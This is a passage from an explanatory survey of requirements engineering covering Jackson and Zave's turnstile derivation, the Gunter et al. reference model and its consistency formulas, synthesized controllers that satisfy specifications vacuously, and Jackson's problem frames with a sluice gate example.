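Other researchers have built general methods from this kind of derivation. Van Lamsweerde, who calls the turnstile a convincing illustration, writes that Michael Jackson's work led his own group to add patterns to their catalogue for requirements that mention something a machine cannot monitor or control. In *Problem Frame Transformations* (2006), Seater and Daniel Jackson describe a procedure they consider very similar to the turnstile derivation. An engineer adds an assumption about one part of the world, uses it to rephrase the requirement in terms of other events, and repeats this until only events at the machine's boundary remain. Each time, the engineer has to prove that the assumption and the new version of the requirement together imply the old version. A step can therefore make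 the requirement stronger, as replacing Enter with Push did, but never weaker.

Seater and Jackson apply this to a temporary traffic light at roadworks, where cars must never be on the narrow stretch in both directions at once. If drivers enter only on green, it is enough that the two green lights never show together. If each pulse from the control unit switches a lamp on or off, it is enough that the numbers of pulses received by the two green lamps are never both odd. Seater and Jackson deliberately ignore the time a car needs to clear the road, so a control unit that met their specification exactly could still send two cars towards each other. A real light has to allow for that time, for the same sort of reason that the turnstile needs its 760 ms.

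### When an assumption fails

Suppose a visitor climbs over the barrier. The machine has met its specification, but someone is in the zoo without having paid, so the zoo has not got what it asked for. The formula Enter ≤ Coin still holds, because Enter means that a visitor pushes the barrier fully home, and the climber did not. If Enter meant that a person gets into the zoo by any route, the formula would fail, and so would the assumption that every entry follows a push. Under either definition, the zoo relies on the barrier being the only way in, which Jackson and Zave do not list as a fact. Godfrey and colleagues do list it for their park, and divide it into facts that someone could check, such as that the fence is too tall to jump and goes too deep to burrow under.

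The list of assumptions, like the clauses in Smith's refrigerator contract, has no obvious end. Van Lamsweerde points out that engineers concerned with security have to treat malicious people as part of the problem, and asks whether the designers of a car's handbrake should consider a thief who releases it. Godfrey and colleagues suggest weighing, for each assumption, how likely it is to fail against how serious the failure would be. A zoo might well decide, for example, that it would lose less money from people occasionally climbing in than it would spend on a higher fence.

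The assumption about the damper is on the list, but it becomes false if the damper wears out. Suppose the barrier then turns in 300 ms. Ann inserts one coin and pushes once, and the machine is programmed to lock 700 ms after her push, which is within its limit. Ann is inside after 300 ms. Ben, who hasn't paid, pushes at 320 ms and is inside at 620 ms. Two people have now entered for one coin, so the payment requirement has failed even though the machine has followed all its rules.

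The machine then locks the barrier at 700 ms, and Cara pays. There have now been two coins and two pushes. When the counts are equal and the barrier is locked, the machine must not unlock it, so it has to keep Cara out even though she has just paid. The formal admission requirement does not cover her, because it protects payers only when there have been fewer entries than coins, and there have been two of each. Counting coins and entries can replace tracking people only while nobody gets in free.

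Jackson and Zave wrote no rule for the case of more pushes than coins, because it can't happen under their assumptions. After Ben's push, the machine could have left the barrier unlocked and let a coach party follow him in without violating its specification. A rule to lock the barrier whenever there are at least as many pushes as coins would have limited the damage, but someone who trusts the assumptions has no reason to write it, because under them it makes no difference.

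*Unifying Requirements and Code* (2016), by Naumchev, Meyer and Rivera, reworks the example in the programming language Eiffel. It keeps the 760 ms limit but wrongly attributes it to the time a person needs to rotate the barrier and enter. The software would still behave correctly on a new turnstile, but a maintenance engineer who believed this explanation would have no reason to check the damper and could miss the fault.

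The derivation also assumes that the barrier is locked before the first signal, and this assumption can fail too. If a technician leaves the barrier unlocked and restarts the computer, visitors can walk in without paying, and the machine does not have to send any signal until there have been more coins than pushes.

### What remained informal

Jackson and Zave describe their derivation as somewhat too informal to count as a proof. The least formal part is the admission requirement. They write its condition, that there have been fewer entries than coins, in logic, but leave its consequence in English, as "The machine will not prevent another Enter event". They thought the consequence was hard to state using only the things that matter to the zoo, and relied on the rules about locking and unlocking to make it precise.

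Naumchev and colleagues did formalise it in Eiffel, a language that lets programmers attach preconditions and postconditions, of the kind Hoare introduced, to each operation. They treat entering as an operation and require its precondition to be true whenever there have been fewer entries than coins. They claim that predicate and temporal logic cannot express this, which seems too strong, since some temporal logics have an operator for what is possible in at least one future. A true precondition also means only that entering would be legitimate at that moment, so the barrier might still not turn.

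Their Eiffel version builds one of the three rules into the program's structure. The part that describes the zoo has access to the turnstile, but not the reverse, so a condition on the turnstile can't mention entries. The version is less faithful on timing. As they describe it, the push that uses up the last coin must lead to a lock within 760 ms, even if another coin drops in the meantime, which would rule out the patient machine that Jackson and Zave preferred.

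Jackson and Zave also admit that their treatment of admission ignores some subtleties about how pushes relate to entries. These subtleties matter for the teacher's second child. At 3,500 ms the machine locks the barrier while the child is still inside it, with two coins paid but only one entry made. The child gets in because a lock has no effect on a barrier that is already past halfway, and the barrier finishes its turn. Both facts are in the opening description of the turnstile but not in the formal assumptions. The assumption about alternation concerns only the order of events and, as Jackson and Zave note, would still be true if nobody ever pushed or entered.

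The formal assumptions do not include a visitor's ability to push an unlocked barrier, either. A barrier that had rusted solid would therefore satisfy them all. The machine would take a visitor's coin and send the unlocking signal within 250 ms, but she would still be outside. On Jackson and Zave's reading, the admission requirement would hold because the rust, not the machine, kept her out.

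## 1997 to 2000: the conditions a specification must meet

Jackson and Zave could not have discovered the rusted barrier from the turnstile derivation. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) addresses the general question of when engineers can call such work finished. Zave recalls that basic issues such as control had puzzled them both, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood them better. The "dark corners" are four areas where they thought the field's foundations were weak or obscure.

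### The four corners

One corner is how formal terms get their meaning. Zave and Jackson use designations for this, as they had already done for the turnstile's five events. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of research in the field, repeats the rule that all terminology should relate to the reality in which people will use the system.

Engineers can also define new terms from ones they already have, such as defining the credit at the turnstile as Coin minus Push. A definition cannot be false and adds no information about the zoo, whereas "the credit never falls below zero" is a claim about what happens there. Confusing the two can hide an assumption. If someone defines a visitor as a person who has paid and gone in, "all visitors have paid" is true by definition, even if people climb the fence to get in without paying.

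Another corner concerns what engineers should describe. A specification written as an abstract picture of the machine, with its stored data and operations, tends to include design decisions that the customer never asked for, which researchers call implementation bias. *Requirements Engineering*, a handbook chapter by Bennaceur, Tun and colleagues (2019), gives the plain example of a rule that programmers must use C#, much like the order to use Ada on Jackson's list.

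Zave and Jackson's remedy is to describe only the environment, once in the indicative mood (as it is) and once in the optative (as we want it to be). A specification also describes the environment, since events shared with the machine happen there too. The University of Waterloo glossary applies this strictly, defining a machine-controlled action as one in the environment that the environment does not control and that the machine is intended to control once someone connects the two. An engineer can therefore write about unlocking signals before any machine exists to send them.

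The third area is control. The formula Push ≤ Coin doesn't show whether visitors keep it true by being honest or the machine has to enforce it. Zave and Jackson therefore require, as they had done for the turnstile, that engineers record for each action whether the environment or the machine controls it and whether the machine shares it.

The last corner is the role of domain knowledge. Programmers refine a description by making it more concrete until it is close to code. Zave and Jackson held that refining a requirement instead means removing everything that the machine cannot observe or bring about, and that each removal depends on a fact about the environment. Without the fact that pushes and entries alternate, Push ≤ Coin would have had no known connection to what the zoo wanted.

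### When the work is finished

The article ends this line of thought with a test for when requirements engineering is complete. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes its five conditions in full. In brief, they are:

1. The customer has accepted each requirement in R, and has agreed that R as a whole expresses everything the customer wants from the project.
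2. Someone has checked that each statement in K is true of the environment.
3. The statements in S do not constrain the environment, mention only shared actions and states, and do not refer to the future.
4. There is a proof that K, S ⊢ R.
5. There is a proof that S and K are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other.

Only the last two conditions call for proofs. Zave and Jackson describe the checks on R and K as informal, because no one can derive a customer's wishes or a nurse's whereabouts. Bennaceur and colleagues paraphrase the check on K as validating each domain property with the stakeholders, the people who stand to gain or lose from the system. This test is weaker than the original condition, which requires the properties to be true, because everyone at a hospital could wrongly agree that there is always a nurse within earshot.

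Godfrey and colleagues tell their students that if a proof of K, S ⊢ R fails, the requirement R may be incorrect or unreasonable, the system specified by S may not do enough, or the engineers may not be assuming enough about the environment in K. Their example is a crossing where the lights never show green in two perpendicular directions at once and the requirement is that cars do not collide. The proof fails until K includes the assumption that drivers obey the lights and cars work properly. The city could instead have the machine do more, and they jokingly suggest steel walls that rise when the light is red, but the argument would then depend on the walls and their power supply working.

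Adding to K takes by far the least effort of these repairs, so it is also the easiest to abuse. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if K and S contradict each other, every requirement follows from them. Jureta shows that the consistency condition prevents this. Without it, every self-contradictory specification would count as a solution. He finds the other parts just as necessary. Without R, any specification consistent with K would do, even one unrelated to anyone's needs. If the two proofs exist, then R is also consistent with K and S, because any course of events that satisfies K and S must also satisfy R.

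Consistency turns out to be a weak safeguard, however. Suppose the patient monitor on the hospital ward can set off either a buzzer or the building's evacuation alarm, and that someone writes a specification under which it sounds the evacuation alarm whenever the reading from the patient's chest falls below the threshold. Let K contain three statements:

- When a patient's heart stops, the sound at the sensor falls below the threshold.
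- There is always a nurse on the ward.
- Everyone leaves the ward when the evacuation alarm sounds.

If the reading ever fell below the threshold, the alarm would sound and everyone would leave, so there would be no nurse on the ward, which contradicts K. K and S therefore imply that the reading never falls below the threshold, and so that no patient's heart ever stops. The requirement that a nurse receives a warning whenever a heart stops is then true because there are no cases to which it applies. The proof is valid, and K and S are consistent, since both hold on a night when nobody's heart stops. But hearts do stop on a real ward, and when one does, this machine sends every nurse out of the building.

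An attentive engineer could still reject the design when checking K. Jackson insists that domain assumptions must hold with the machine installed and running, and this machine makes the second statement false. But this check is informal, and here it depends on someone noticing how one statement about the ward interacts with another and with the specification. A proof could be a more reliable check.

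### The reference model of 2000

Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave supplied the missing condition in *A reference model for requirements and specifications*. The four had worked with two colleagues on a formal treatment of a village telephone system for a 1998 conference on theorem proving. Their model has five artifacts, including the program and the computer, which *Four Dark Corners* had left out, and it uses W in place of that paper's K.

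| Artifact | What it describes | Phenomena it may mention |
|---|---|---|
| W, the domain assumptions | What is true of the environment | eₕ, eᵥ, sᵥ |
| R, the requirements | What the customer wants of the environment | eₕ, eᵥ, sᵥ |
| S, the specification | What the machine must do where it meets the environment | eᵥ, sᵥ |
| P, the program | What the software does | eᵥ, sᵥ, sₕ |
| M, the programming platform | How the computer and its devices behave | eᵥ, sᵥ, sₕ |

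The symbols in the right-hand column stand for four classes of phenomena. The letter shows who controls them, e for the environment and s for the system, which here means the machine. The subscript shows whether the other side can see them, h for hidden and v for visible. On the ward:

| | Environment controls | Machine controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the other side | eₕ: whether the heart is beating, whether a nurse knows about it | sₕ: the program's variables |
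| Visible to both sides | eᵥ: the sound at the sensor | sᵥ: the buzzer and the evacuation alarm |

The specification describes only the visible phenomena, so it is the only artifact that both a hospital manager and a programmer can read without learning about the other's work. *Four Dark Corners* did not need sₕ, because the machine's hidden variables are not part of the environment.

In the formulas, e without a subscript stands for all the phenomena that the environment controls, and s without a subscript for all those that the machine controls. Each letter can be read as a whole course of events, such as everything the sensor picks up in one night. The sign ∀ means "for all", ∃ means "there is at least one", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

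**Formula 1, adequacy:** ∀ e, s: W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R

The requirement holds whenever the world is as W describes and the program runs on its platform. This condition is K, S ⊢ R with the finished machine in place of the specification.

**Formula 2, consistency of the domain knowledge:** ∃ e, s: W

At least one course of events satisfies W. Otherwise W would contradict itself, and every program would be adequate.

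**Formula 3, relative consistency:** ∀ eᵥ: (∃ eₕ, s: W) ⇒ (∃ s: M ∧ P) ∧ (∀ s: (M ∧ P) ⇒ ∃ eₕ: W)

This condition applies to every course of events that W allows, considering only the events visible to the machine. One example is a night on which the sound at the sensor drops at three o'clock. The machine must have some response to those events, and every response it could make must leave W true for some course of hidden events.

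Relative consistency rules out machines, such as the monitor with the evacuation alarm, that succeed only by making their assumptions about the world false. W allows the reading to fall, for instance on a ward where the machine does nothing about it. When the reading falls, the monitor sets off the evacuation alarm and everyone leaves. W requires a nurse to be present, so no course of hidden events can then make W true. The monitor satisfies Formulas 1 and 2 but fails Formula 3.

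This works only because W includes the third statement, about people leaving. Without it, the evacuation alarm would have been just another output, and checking Formula 3 would have revealed no problem. The same applies to the ward that buys monitors and then gives each nurse two corridors. The formulas cannot show that problem unless W describes how managers respond to new equipment.

### Buyer and seller

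Formulas 1 and 3 each mention the ward and the program, so anyone checking them would have to understand both. Gunter and colleagues put the specification between the ward and the program, and gave separate duties to a buyer, such as the hospital, and a seller, who builds the machine. The buyer has to establish Formula 2 and the following two conditions.

**Formula 4, adequacy of the specification:** ∀ e, s: W ∧ S ⇒ R

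**Formula 5, relative consistency of the specification:** ∀ eᵥ: (∃ eₕ, s: W) ⇒ (∃ s: S) ∧ (∀ s: S ⇒ ∃ eₕ: W)

These are Formulas 1 and 3 with S in place of M ∧ P. The buyer can check them before choosing a seller and without seeing any code. The seller must make sure that the program on its platform meets the specification.

**Formula 6, the seller's duty:** ∀ eᵥ: (∃ s: S) ⇒ (∃ s: M ∧ P) ∧ (∀ s: (M ∧ P) ⇒ S)

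If S permits some response to a sequence of visible events, the program must have a response, and every response it could make must be one that S permits. The formula contains neither W nor R, so the seller doesn't need to know anything about hearts or nurses.

The split also settles some arguments about blame for failures that affect the patient in the same way. If a pump beside the bed keeps the sound above the threshold after the heart has stopped, W was false and the buyer is responsible. If the room is quiet and the sensor reports a sound anyway, the fault is in M, which is the seller's responsibility.

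The first half of Formula 5 replaces the 1997 rule that a specification must not constrain the environment. Consider Push ≤ Coin as a specification for the turnstile. W allows a course of events with one push and no coin, provided the barrier is unlocked. Push is then 1 and Coin is 0, so no signal from the machine can satisfy S, and Formula 5 fails. The rule against referring to the future has no such replacement. A specification that told the monitor to sound the buzzer one minute before the reading fell would pass Formula 5, because for every night there is a suitable time to sound it. The seller would have to discover that no program on a real platform can do this.

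### Why not a simpler condition?

Formula 5 has two quantifiers nested inside a third, and it is tempting to replace it with something shorter. The obvious candidate is that W and S are consistent, which is the 1997 condition, and the evacuation alarm passes that. A better attempt is to require that for every course of visible events that W allows, there is at least one way for S and W to hold together:

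∀ eᵥ: (∃ eₕ, s: W) ⇒ (∃ eₕ, s: W ∧ S)

This rejects the evacuation alarm, but it fails if a specification offers a choice. Let S1 be the sensible specification, under which the machine sounds the buzzer whenever the reading falls and never touches the evacuation alarm. Let S2 be the one with the evacuation alarm. Now suppose that the hospital's document permits either, so that

S = S1 ∨ S2

where ∨ means "or". When the reading falls, there is a way for S and W to hold together, namely through S1, so the shorter condition is satisfied. Formula 4 is satisfied too. S1 together with W gives the nurse a warning, and S2 together with W never lets a heart stop in the first place. The hospital signs the contract. The seller, who has no reason to prefer one output to the other, connects the monitor to the evacuation alarm and so meets Formula 6 exactly.

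The mistake was to check only that at least one permitted response is possible. The seller chooses the response, so every permitted response must be possible. The "for all s" in Formula 5 imposes this requirement, and S2 makes S1 ∨ S2 fail it.

A stronger condition goes wrong in the opposite direction. Someone might want the machine's responses to fit every course of hidden events that W allows, instead of only one:

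∀ e: (∃ s: W) ⇒ (∃ s: S) ∧ (∀ s: S ⇒ W)

W allows a night on which the reading falls and no nurse knows, provided the buzzer stays silent. Under S1 the buzzer sounds, and W then implies that a nurse knows, so S1 does not fit this night and fails the test. Any machine that affects the hidden part of the world would fail in the same way, and people usually buy a machine to have such an effect. The hidden events must therefore be allowed to depend on what the machine does, which is why Formula 5 has "there is at least one eₕ" after the machine's response.

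### What follows from the buyer's and seller's duties

If the buyer and the seller each do their part, the finished machine meets Formulas 1 and 3, and neither has to check the formulas directly.

To derive Formula 1, take any course of events in which W, M and P all hold. W allows its visible events, so by Formula 5, S permits some response to them. Formula 6 therefore applies, and whatever the program does satisfies S. Since W and S both hold, R follows by Formula 4.

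Formula 3 follows from Formulas 5 and 6. For any visible events that W allows, S permits at least one response by Formula 5, so the program has a response by Formula 6, which proves the first half of Formula 3. By Formula 6, S also permits every response the program makes, and by Formula 5 each of those responses leaves W true for some hidden events, which proves the second half.

Adequacy therefore depends on Formulas 4, 5 and 6, and relative consistency on 5 and 6 alone. The article appears to swap these two sets. Adequacy can't follow from Formulas 5 and 6 alone, because neither contains R, the requirement. The slip doesn't affect the result, since a buyer and seller who meet all three formulas get both properties.

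The derivation of Formula 1 also relies on Formula 5's guarantee that S permits some response. Without it, the seller's duty would lapse for any events that S did not cover, and the program could do anything.

### A flaw in the four-variable model

Bennaceur and colleagues call Zave and Jackson's criteria closely related to the four-variable model of Parnas and Jan Madey. Gunter and colleagues found that a system nobody could build could still satisfy that model's conditions, and gave a numerical counterexample. A heated hut in a polar winter illustrates such a case.

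The monitored variable m is the outdoor temperature, and the controlled variable c is the heater's power in kilowatts.

| Relation | Content | When it is 5 degrees below zero |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | m is always below zero and c is always above zero | m = −5, c is some positive number |
| REQ | c = −m, one kilowatt for each degree of frost | c should be 5 |
| IN | The reading i equals m | i = −5 |
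| SOF | The output o equals i | o = −5 |
| OUT | The power c equals o | c = −5 |

The software counts as acceptable if NAT, IN, SOF and OUT together imply REQ. Because the programmer has forgotten a minus sign, IN, SOF and OUT make c equal to m, which is negative, so the heater would have to run at minus five kilowatts. But NAT makes c positive, so the four relations can never all hold. Contradictory relations imply any statement, including REQ, so the faulty software counts as acceptable.

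Parnas and Madey also set conditions for checking that the task was feasible. For every temperature that nature allows, the sensor must give some reading, and there must be a power setting that is both required and physically possible. The hut meets these conditions too, since the sensor always gives a reading and five kilowatts is a possible setting at minus five degrees. The conditions show that a good program exists, but the bad program is still accepted because it satisfies the acceptance condition vacuously.

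The program fails Formula 3. With NAT as W, IN and OUT as the platform M, and SOF as the program P, W allows the visible event of a temperature of −5, but the machine's only response is a power of −5, which W rules out. With the minus sign restored, the response is 5, W holds, and the program passes. The result would be the same if the sensor and the heater were part of the environment, as they are when the machine is only the software.

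An afternoon of testing would reveal the fault, because someone in the hut would notice the cold. But Parnas and Madey meant their conditions for documents that engineers check before the hut is built.

### Machines that are supposed to stop people

Gunter and colleagues admit that relative consistency can be too strong a condition for a system whose purpose is to prevent events that the environment controls.

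The turnstile is an example. The zoo's assumptions allow a sequence of visible events with one push and no coins, for instance if the machine unlocks the barrier beforehand. But the machine that Jackson and Zave specified will not unlock the barrier until someone inserts a coin, which is what the zoo wants, and nobody can push a locked barrier. The assumptions therefore rule out the machine's response to these events, so the turnstile fails Formula 5.

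The formula goes wrong here because it treats the visible events as given and then checks whether the machine's behavior fits them. This is reasonable for the sound of a patient's chest, which no buzzer can change, but not for Push, which visitors control and the machine can block. The zoo's turnstile reports only successful pushes. An engineer could avoid the problem by using a turnstile that reported every attempt to push. The visible event would then be the attempt, which a lock does not prevent, and the machine would control whether the barrier turned.

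Researchers met the same difficulty in reactive synthesis, where a tool constructs a program automatically from a formula. The engineer writes assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G for the system, and the tool looks for a program that makes A ⇒ G true. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) warns that the resulting system may satisfy the formula by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. A human programmer would probably not think of connecting a heart monitor to the evacuation alarm, but a tool might, because it searches for any program that satisfies the formula.

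Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that existing tools regularly produce programs of this kind. They used a tool called slugs to produce a program that controls a robot in a maze of two rows and three columns, where the rows connect only through the middle column. The robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. A second robot in the same maze is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners.

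The first robot could wait for the second to clear the middle and then cross, but Slugs produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has gone up, the first moves into the lower left corner and stays there permanently. The second robot can never reach that corner again, so the assumption about it is false, the implication A ⇒ G is true, and the first robot meets its specification even though it no longer visits its own corners.

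Majumdar and colleagues add a condition they call non-conflictingness. At every point the program can lead to, the environment must still be able to do the things it was assumed to keep doing. The robot in the corner violates this condition. With the condition added, their algorithm produces the polite solution, and its running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's.

They also prove that adding another clause to G cannot achieve the same effect. A clause in G is true or false of a single run, and a run in which the second robot never returns to its corner does not show whether it could have. The condition concerns what remains possible, which depends on all the runs the program allows.

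This condition separates the turnstile from the robot better than Formula 3 does. While the barrier is locked, a visitor cannot push, but she can still put in a coin and then push, so an assumption that visitors keep coming through can always come true. A turnstile that locked permanently after the first visitor would let nobody in without paying, but it would fail the condition.

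## 2001: problem frames and the kinds of world a machine can face

The formula K, S ⊢ R has the same form for a heart monitor, a turnstile and a word processor, but what engineers can safely write in K differs greatly because hearts, barriers and text files behave differently. In *Problem Analysis Using Small Problem Frames* (1999), Jackson called the general account "a grossly insufficient basis for software engineering practice". Other engineers specialise, so nobody expects one person to design both car brakes and telephone networks. Jackson wanted software developers to recognise kinds of problem in a similar way, and proposed problem frames. Each frame describes a class of simple problems by the parts of the world involved and their connections to the machine. He introduced the idea in a 1995 book and set out five basic frames in *Problem Frames* (2001).

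Programmers already had catalogues of solutions, such as design patterns, which are reusable arrangements of program parts. But two programs with the same internal arrangement may need different arguments to show that they meet their requirements. A list of party guests and a display of lift positions in a hotel lobby could both be a table of records with a screen attached. The guest list is whatever the hosts enter, whereas the display can show the lift on the third floor when it is somewhere else.

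### Causal, lexical and biddable domains

Jackson uses "domain" for any distinct part of the world that matters to a problem. *Problem Analysis and Structure*, a paper he wrote for a summer school in 2000, distinguishes three kinds of domain besides the machine.

In a causal domain, events and states lead to one another in predictable ways. Switching on a lift's motor winds the cable, which raises the car, which changes a sensor at the next floor. Engineers can rely on such chains to produce effects far from the machine, but not completely, because parts such as the motor can fail.

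A lexical domain consists of data, such as a text file or a database. It is physically a pattern on a disk, but its important relations hold by definition. Jackson compares a bicycle with one wheel, which is broken, to a pair of integers with only one integer, which is not a pair at all. Lexical domains are passive, so engineers may assume that they change only when something operates on them.

A biddable domain consists of people, whom the designers can instruct but not compel. Physical laws still rule out some behaviour. The operator of a steel press cannot have one hand under the hammer while the other holds down a button six feet away, and a safe design can depend on that. Jackson thinks people vary widely in how reliably they follow instructions. Pilots and train drivers almost always follow procedure, so engineers may describe the correct behaviour, assume it, and deal with mistakes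 separately. Engineers cannot expect users of a cash machine to follow a manual, so their description has to allow any behaviour that is physically possible.

Professional staff may also behave more like the cash machine's users than a designer would like. In the conference talk *Problems, Solutions and Requirements*, Jackson (2008) describes a hospital where staff had to log in and out each time they used a patient's record, to leave a trail of who did what. Logging in took 15 to 30 seconds, and emergency treatment is often extremely urgent, so a few people logged in at the start of the shift and everybody used their sessions. The assumption that the person typing was the person logged in was no longer true.

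An engineer may classify the same thing differently for different purposes. A patient whose knee jerks when a doctor taps it is, for that moment, a causal domain.

### How to read a problem diagram

Jackson (2002), in *Problem Frames*, a lecture at MIT with the same title as the book, includes an irrigation gate that must be fully open for ten minutes in every three hours and fully shut the rest of the time. A motor moves the gate, and there is a sensor at each end of its travel. The diagram has three shapes in a row:

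- A rectangle with stripes down one side stands for the machine, here the sluice controller.
- A plain rectangle stands for the gate and its motor. A letter C in the corner marks it as causal. B would mean biddable and X lexical.
- A dashed oval stands for the requirement that the gate follow the schedule.

A solid line between the machine and the gate represents their shared phenomena. In its label, SC!{Clockwise, Anticlockwise, On, Off} means that the sluice controller controls those four signals to the motor, and GM!{Top, Bottom} means that the gate and motor control the states of the two sensors. A dashed line from the oval to the gate is labelled {Open, Shut}, the phenomena that the requirement mentions. An arrowhead on a dashed line means that the requirement constrains the domain it points to. Without an arrowhead, the requirement only refers to the domain.

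The two lines have different labels, and the argument has to connect them. The farmer cares whether the gate is open, but the machine has access only to the sensor at the top. Someone has to write down the assumption that the sensor is on exactly when the gate is open, which would be false if a twig were wedged against the sensor. If the wiring between the machine and the gate were slow or unreliable, it would need its own rectangle in the diagram.

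### The five basic frames

Each frame has a frame concern, Jackson's term for an outline of the argument that engineers must make before they can trust a machine for that kind of problem. *Problem Frame Patterns* (Wirfs-Brock, Taylor and Noble, 2006) sets out several of these arguments as numbered steps for practising developers.

| Frame | Example | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Required behaviour | The irrigation gate on its schedule | The machine's signals, given how the gate and motor respond, keep the gate where the schedule wants it |
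| Commanded behaviour | An operator starts and stops a conveyor | For every command, the machine rejects it if it is invalid, ignores it if it is not viable at that moment, and otherwise sends signals that have the commanded effect |
| Information display | A car's speedometer and distance counter | The machine can infer the state of the world from what reaches it, and the display then shows that state |
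| Simple workpieces | An editor for a list of parties and guests | Each sensible command changes the document as it should, and senseless ones do nothing |
| Transformation | A statistical report on the messages in a mailbox | The machine can work through the input and write the output in an order that gives the required relation between them |

In an information problem, the machine must rely on inference to report on a part of the world it cannot affect. Jackson's car computer receives one pulse for each turn of a rear wheel. Calculating distance from these pulses requires assuming a circumference for the tyre, which shrinks with wear, and assuming that the wheel never slides.

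Transformation is perhaps the only one of the five frames where a proof in Hoare's style can cover nearly the whole argument, because the input and the output are both data. But the mailbox analysis includes reply times, and someone who answered by telephone will appear not to have replied.

### An operator at the sluice gate

At a requirements conference in 2004, Robin Laney, Jackson and two colleagues presented a version of the gate problem with an operator as well as a schedule. Laney's slides on that work, *Jackson Problem Frames and the Composition Problem*, treat the operator's part as a commanded behaviour problem, where the requirement is that the gate should respond to the operator's commands to raise, lower and halt it.

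In the diagram, solid lines connect the machine's rectangle to two plain rectangles, the gate (C) and the operator (B). The machine controls the signals "up", "down" and "off" to the gate, and the gate controls the signals "top" and "bottom" to the machine. The operator controls the three commands. A dashed line with an arrowhead runs from the requirement's oval to the gate. The dashed line from the oval to the operator has no arrowhead, because the requirement refers to the operator's commands but places no duty on the operator.

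The domain assumptions about the gate are these:

1. When stopped, it responds to "up" by moving upwards, unless it is already fully open.
2. When stopped, it responds to "down" by moving downwards, unless it is already fully shut.
3. When it receives "off", its motor stops and so does the gate.
4. It sends "top" when it is fully open and "bottom" when it is fully shut.

The only assumption about the operator is that he uses each command to request the corresponding movement. He may do so at any time and in any order.

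In Laney's specification, the machine responds to "raise" by sending "off" one time step later and "up" one step after that. It responds to "lower" with "off" and then "down", and to "halt" with "off". If the operator gives the "lower" command while the gate is rising, "off" stops the gate, by assumption 3, and "down" then lowers it, by assumption 2. The machine has to send "off" first because the assumptions do not cover a moving gate that receives "down". The gate might reverse, or the gears might strip.

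The argument fails in three other cases. The slides formalise the requirement to say that the gate must be moving upwards at some time after every "raise". If the gate is already fully open, a machine could guarantee this only by lowering it a little and raising it again. The frame concern already covers such cases, because a machine may ignore a command that is not viable. The requirement should therefore apply only to commands that can be carried out.

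The next gap is at the top of the gate's travel. No rule makes the machine switch off the motor when it receives "top", and the assumptions do not include a motor that cuts out by itself. An engineer could close the gap by assuming that the operator always gives the command to halt when the gate is up. But if the operator is away, the motor will go on pulling against the frame. It is much safer for the machine to send "off" when it receives "top" or "bottom", because that depends only on a sensor.

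Timing causes the remaining failure. If the operator commands the gate to rise at step 0 and to halt at step 1, the machine sends "off" at step 1 and then both "up" and "off" at step 2. The assumptions do not determine which signal takes effect. If "up" does, the gate rises even though the operator's last command was to halt. The operator would not have to act unusually fast for this to happen. The slides count three hours as 180 steps, so each step is a minute, though that scale may not be meant for the operator's commands. The requirement sets no limit on delay, so a gate that took two minutes to respond would still satisfy it.

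A repaired specification could have four rules:

- On "raise", cancel any signals still waiting and send "off". Then send "up", unless the gate is fully open.
- On "lower", cancel any signals still waiting and send "off". Then send "down", unless the gate is fully shut.
- On "halt", cancel any signals still waiting and send "off".
- On "top" or "bottom", send "off" at once.

Now the argument works for any sequence of commands. After "halt", the gate stops by assumption 3 and stays stopped, since no signal is waiting. After "raise", a gate that is not fully open stops, then moves upwards by assumption 1 until the next command or until it reaches the top. A fully open gate stays where it is. Lowering works the same way in reverse. None of these steps depends on what the operator does next, which matters because the operator may do anything.

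The argument does not establish that the operator wants what he asks for. If he confuses two buttons and floods a field, the requirement is still met, because it concerns his commands. The argument also leaves out the water. Hall (2006) gives the water its own rectangle and requires it to flow in the field for ten minutes every three hours, so the engineers also have to assume that there is water behind the gate.

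### Initial states, identities and unreliable parts

To apply the first of the four rules, the machine must determine whether the gate is fully open. It can store the last "top" signal, but a power cut erases that record, and a gate that is already open does not send the signal again. Jackson calls this the initialisation concern. Setting a program's variables is easy, but the world also has an initial state, as when a technician left the zoo's turnstile unlocked. In Jackson's own version of the gate, "top" and "bottom" are states that the machine can read at any time, which removes this difficulty.

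He uses a parcel sorter to explain several other concerns. Parcels slide down branching pipes to bins, and a computer sets the switches at the junctions. A reader scans each parcel's label at the entrance. After that, sensors in the pipes report only that a parcel has passed, so the computer keeps a queue of the parcels in each pipe to work out which one it was. Jackson calls the missing information a connection difficulty, and the queues solve it only if parcels never overtake one another.

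If two parcels change places, the computer sends each to the other's bin. It is also supposed to report misrouted parcels, but it identifies arrivals using the same queues it uses for routing, so it treats both as correctly delivered. Jackson would add a separate subproblem, an audit, to detect overtaking and jams and stop the conveyor. A jam should be fairly easy to detect because an expected signal doesn't arrive. Overtaking looks much harder to detect because a sensor gives the same signal whichever parcel passes.

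The computer also needs a record of which sensor is connected to which input line, a problem Jackson calls an identities difficulty. A person can enter this information, or the computer can set every switch to the left, send one parcel through and record the order in which the lines respond.

The reliability concern is that causal and biddable domains do not always behave as described. Engineers should provide for failures according to their likelihood, their consequences and the cost of providing for them. The breakage concern is that the machine's signals may damage something, for example by moving a switch with a parcel inside it. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, adds that neither concern arises for lexical domains. So once engineers have classified the parts of the world, they know which concerns to check for each.

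### Combining subproblems

Jackson expected few realistic problems, if any, to fit a single basic frame. Engineers divide a large problem into subproblems that each fit one, with their own machine, domains and requirement, and work out each subproblem as if the others did not exist. They then combine the machines, which usually run side by side on one computer.

Subproblems can interfere when they share a domain. If the building manager changes a lift's priority rules while the lift program is reading them, the program may get a mix of old and new rules. Making one wait for the other prevents this, but some clashes need a decision from the customer. In a library system, for example, one subproblem handles memberships and another handles loans, and neither determines whether someone with a week of membership left may borrow a book for two weeks.

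Requirements can also contradict each other. The schedule requires the gate to be open for the first ten minutes of each three-hour period, but the operator may want it shut at minute four. Laney and colleagues list four responses: allow the interference, let only one machine act at a time, give one machine priority, or give priority to particular events. Under the last, "halt" might override the schedule while "lower" would not. They place a controller between the two machines and the gate. Each machine sends the controller signals and prohibitions, such as no "down" for ten minutes, and the controller decides what reaches the gate.

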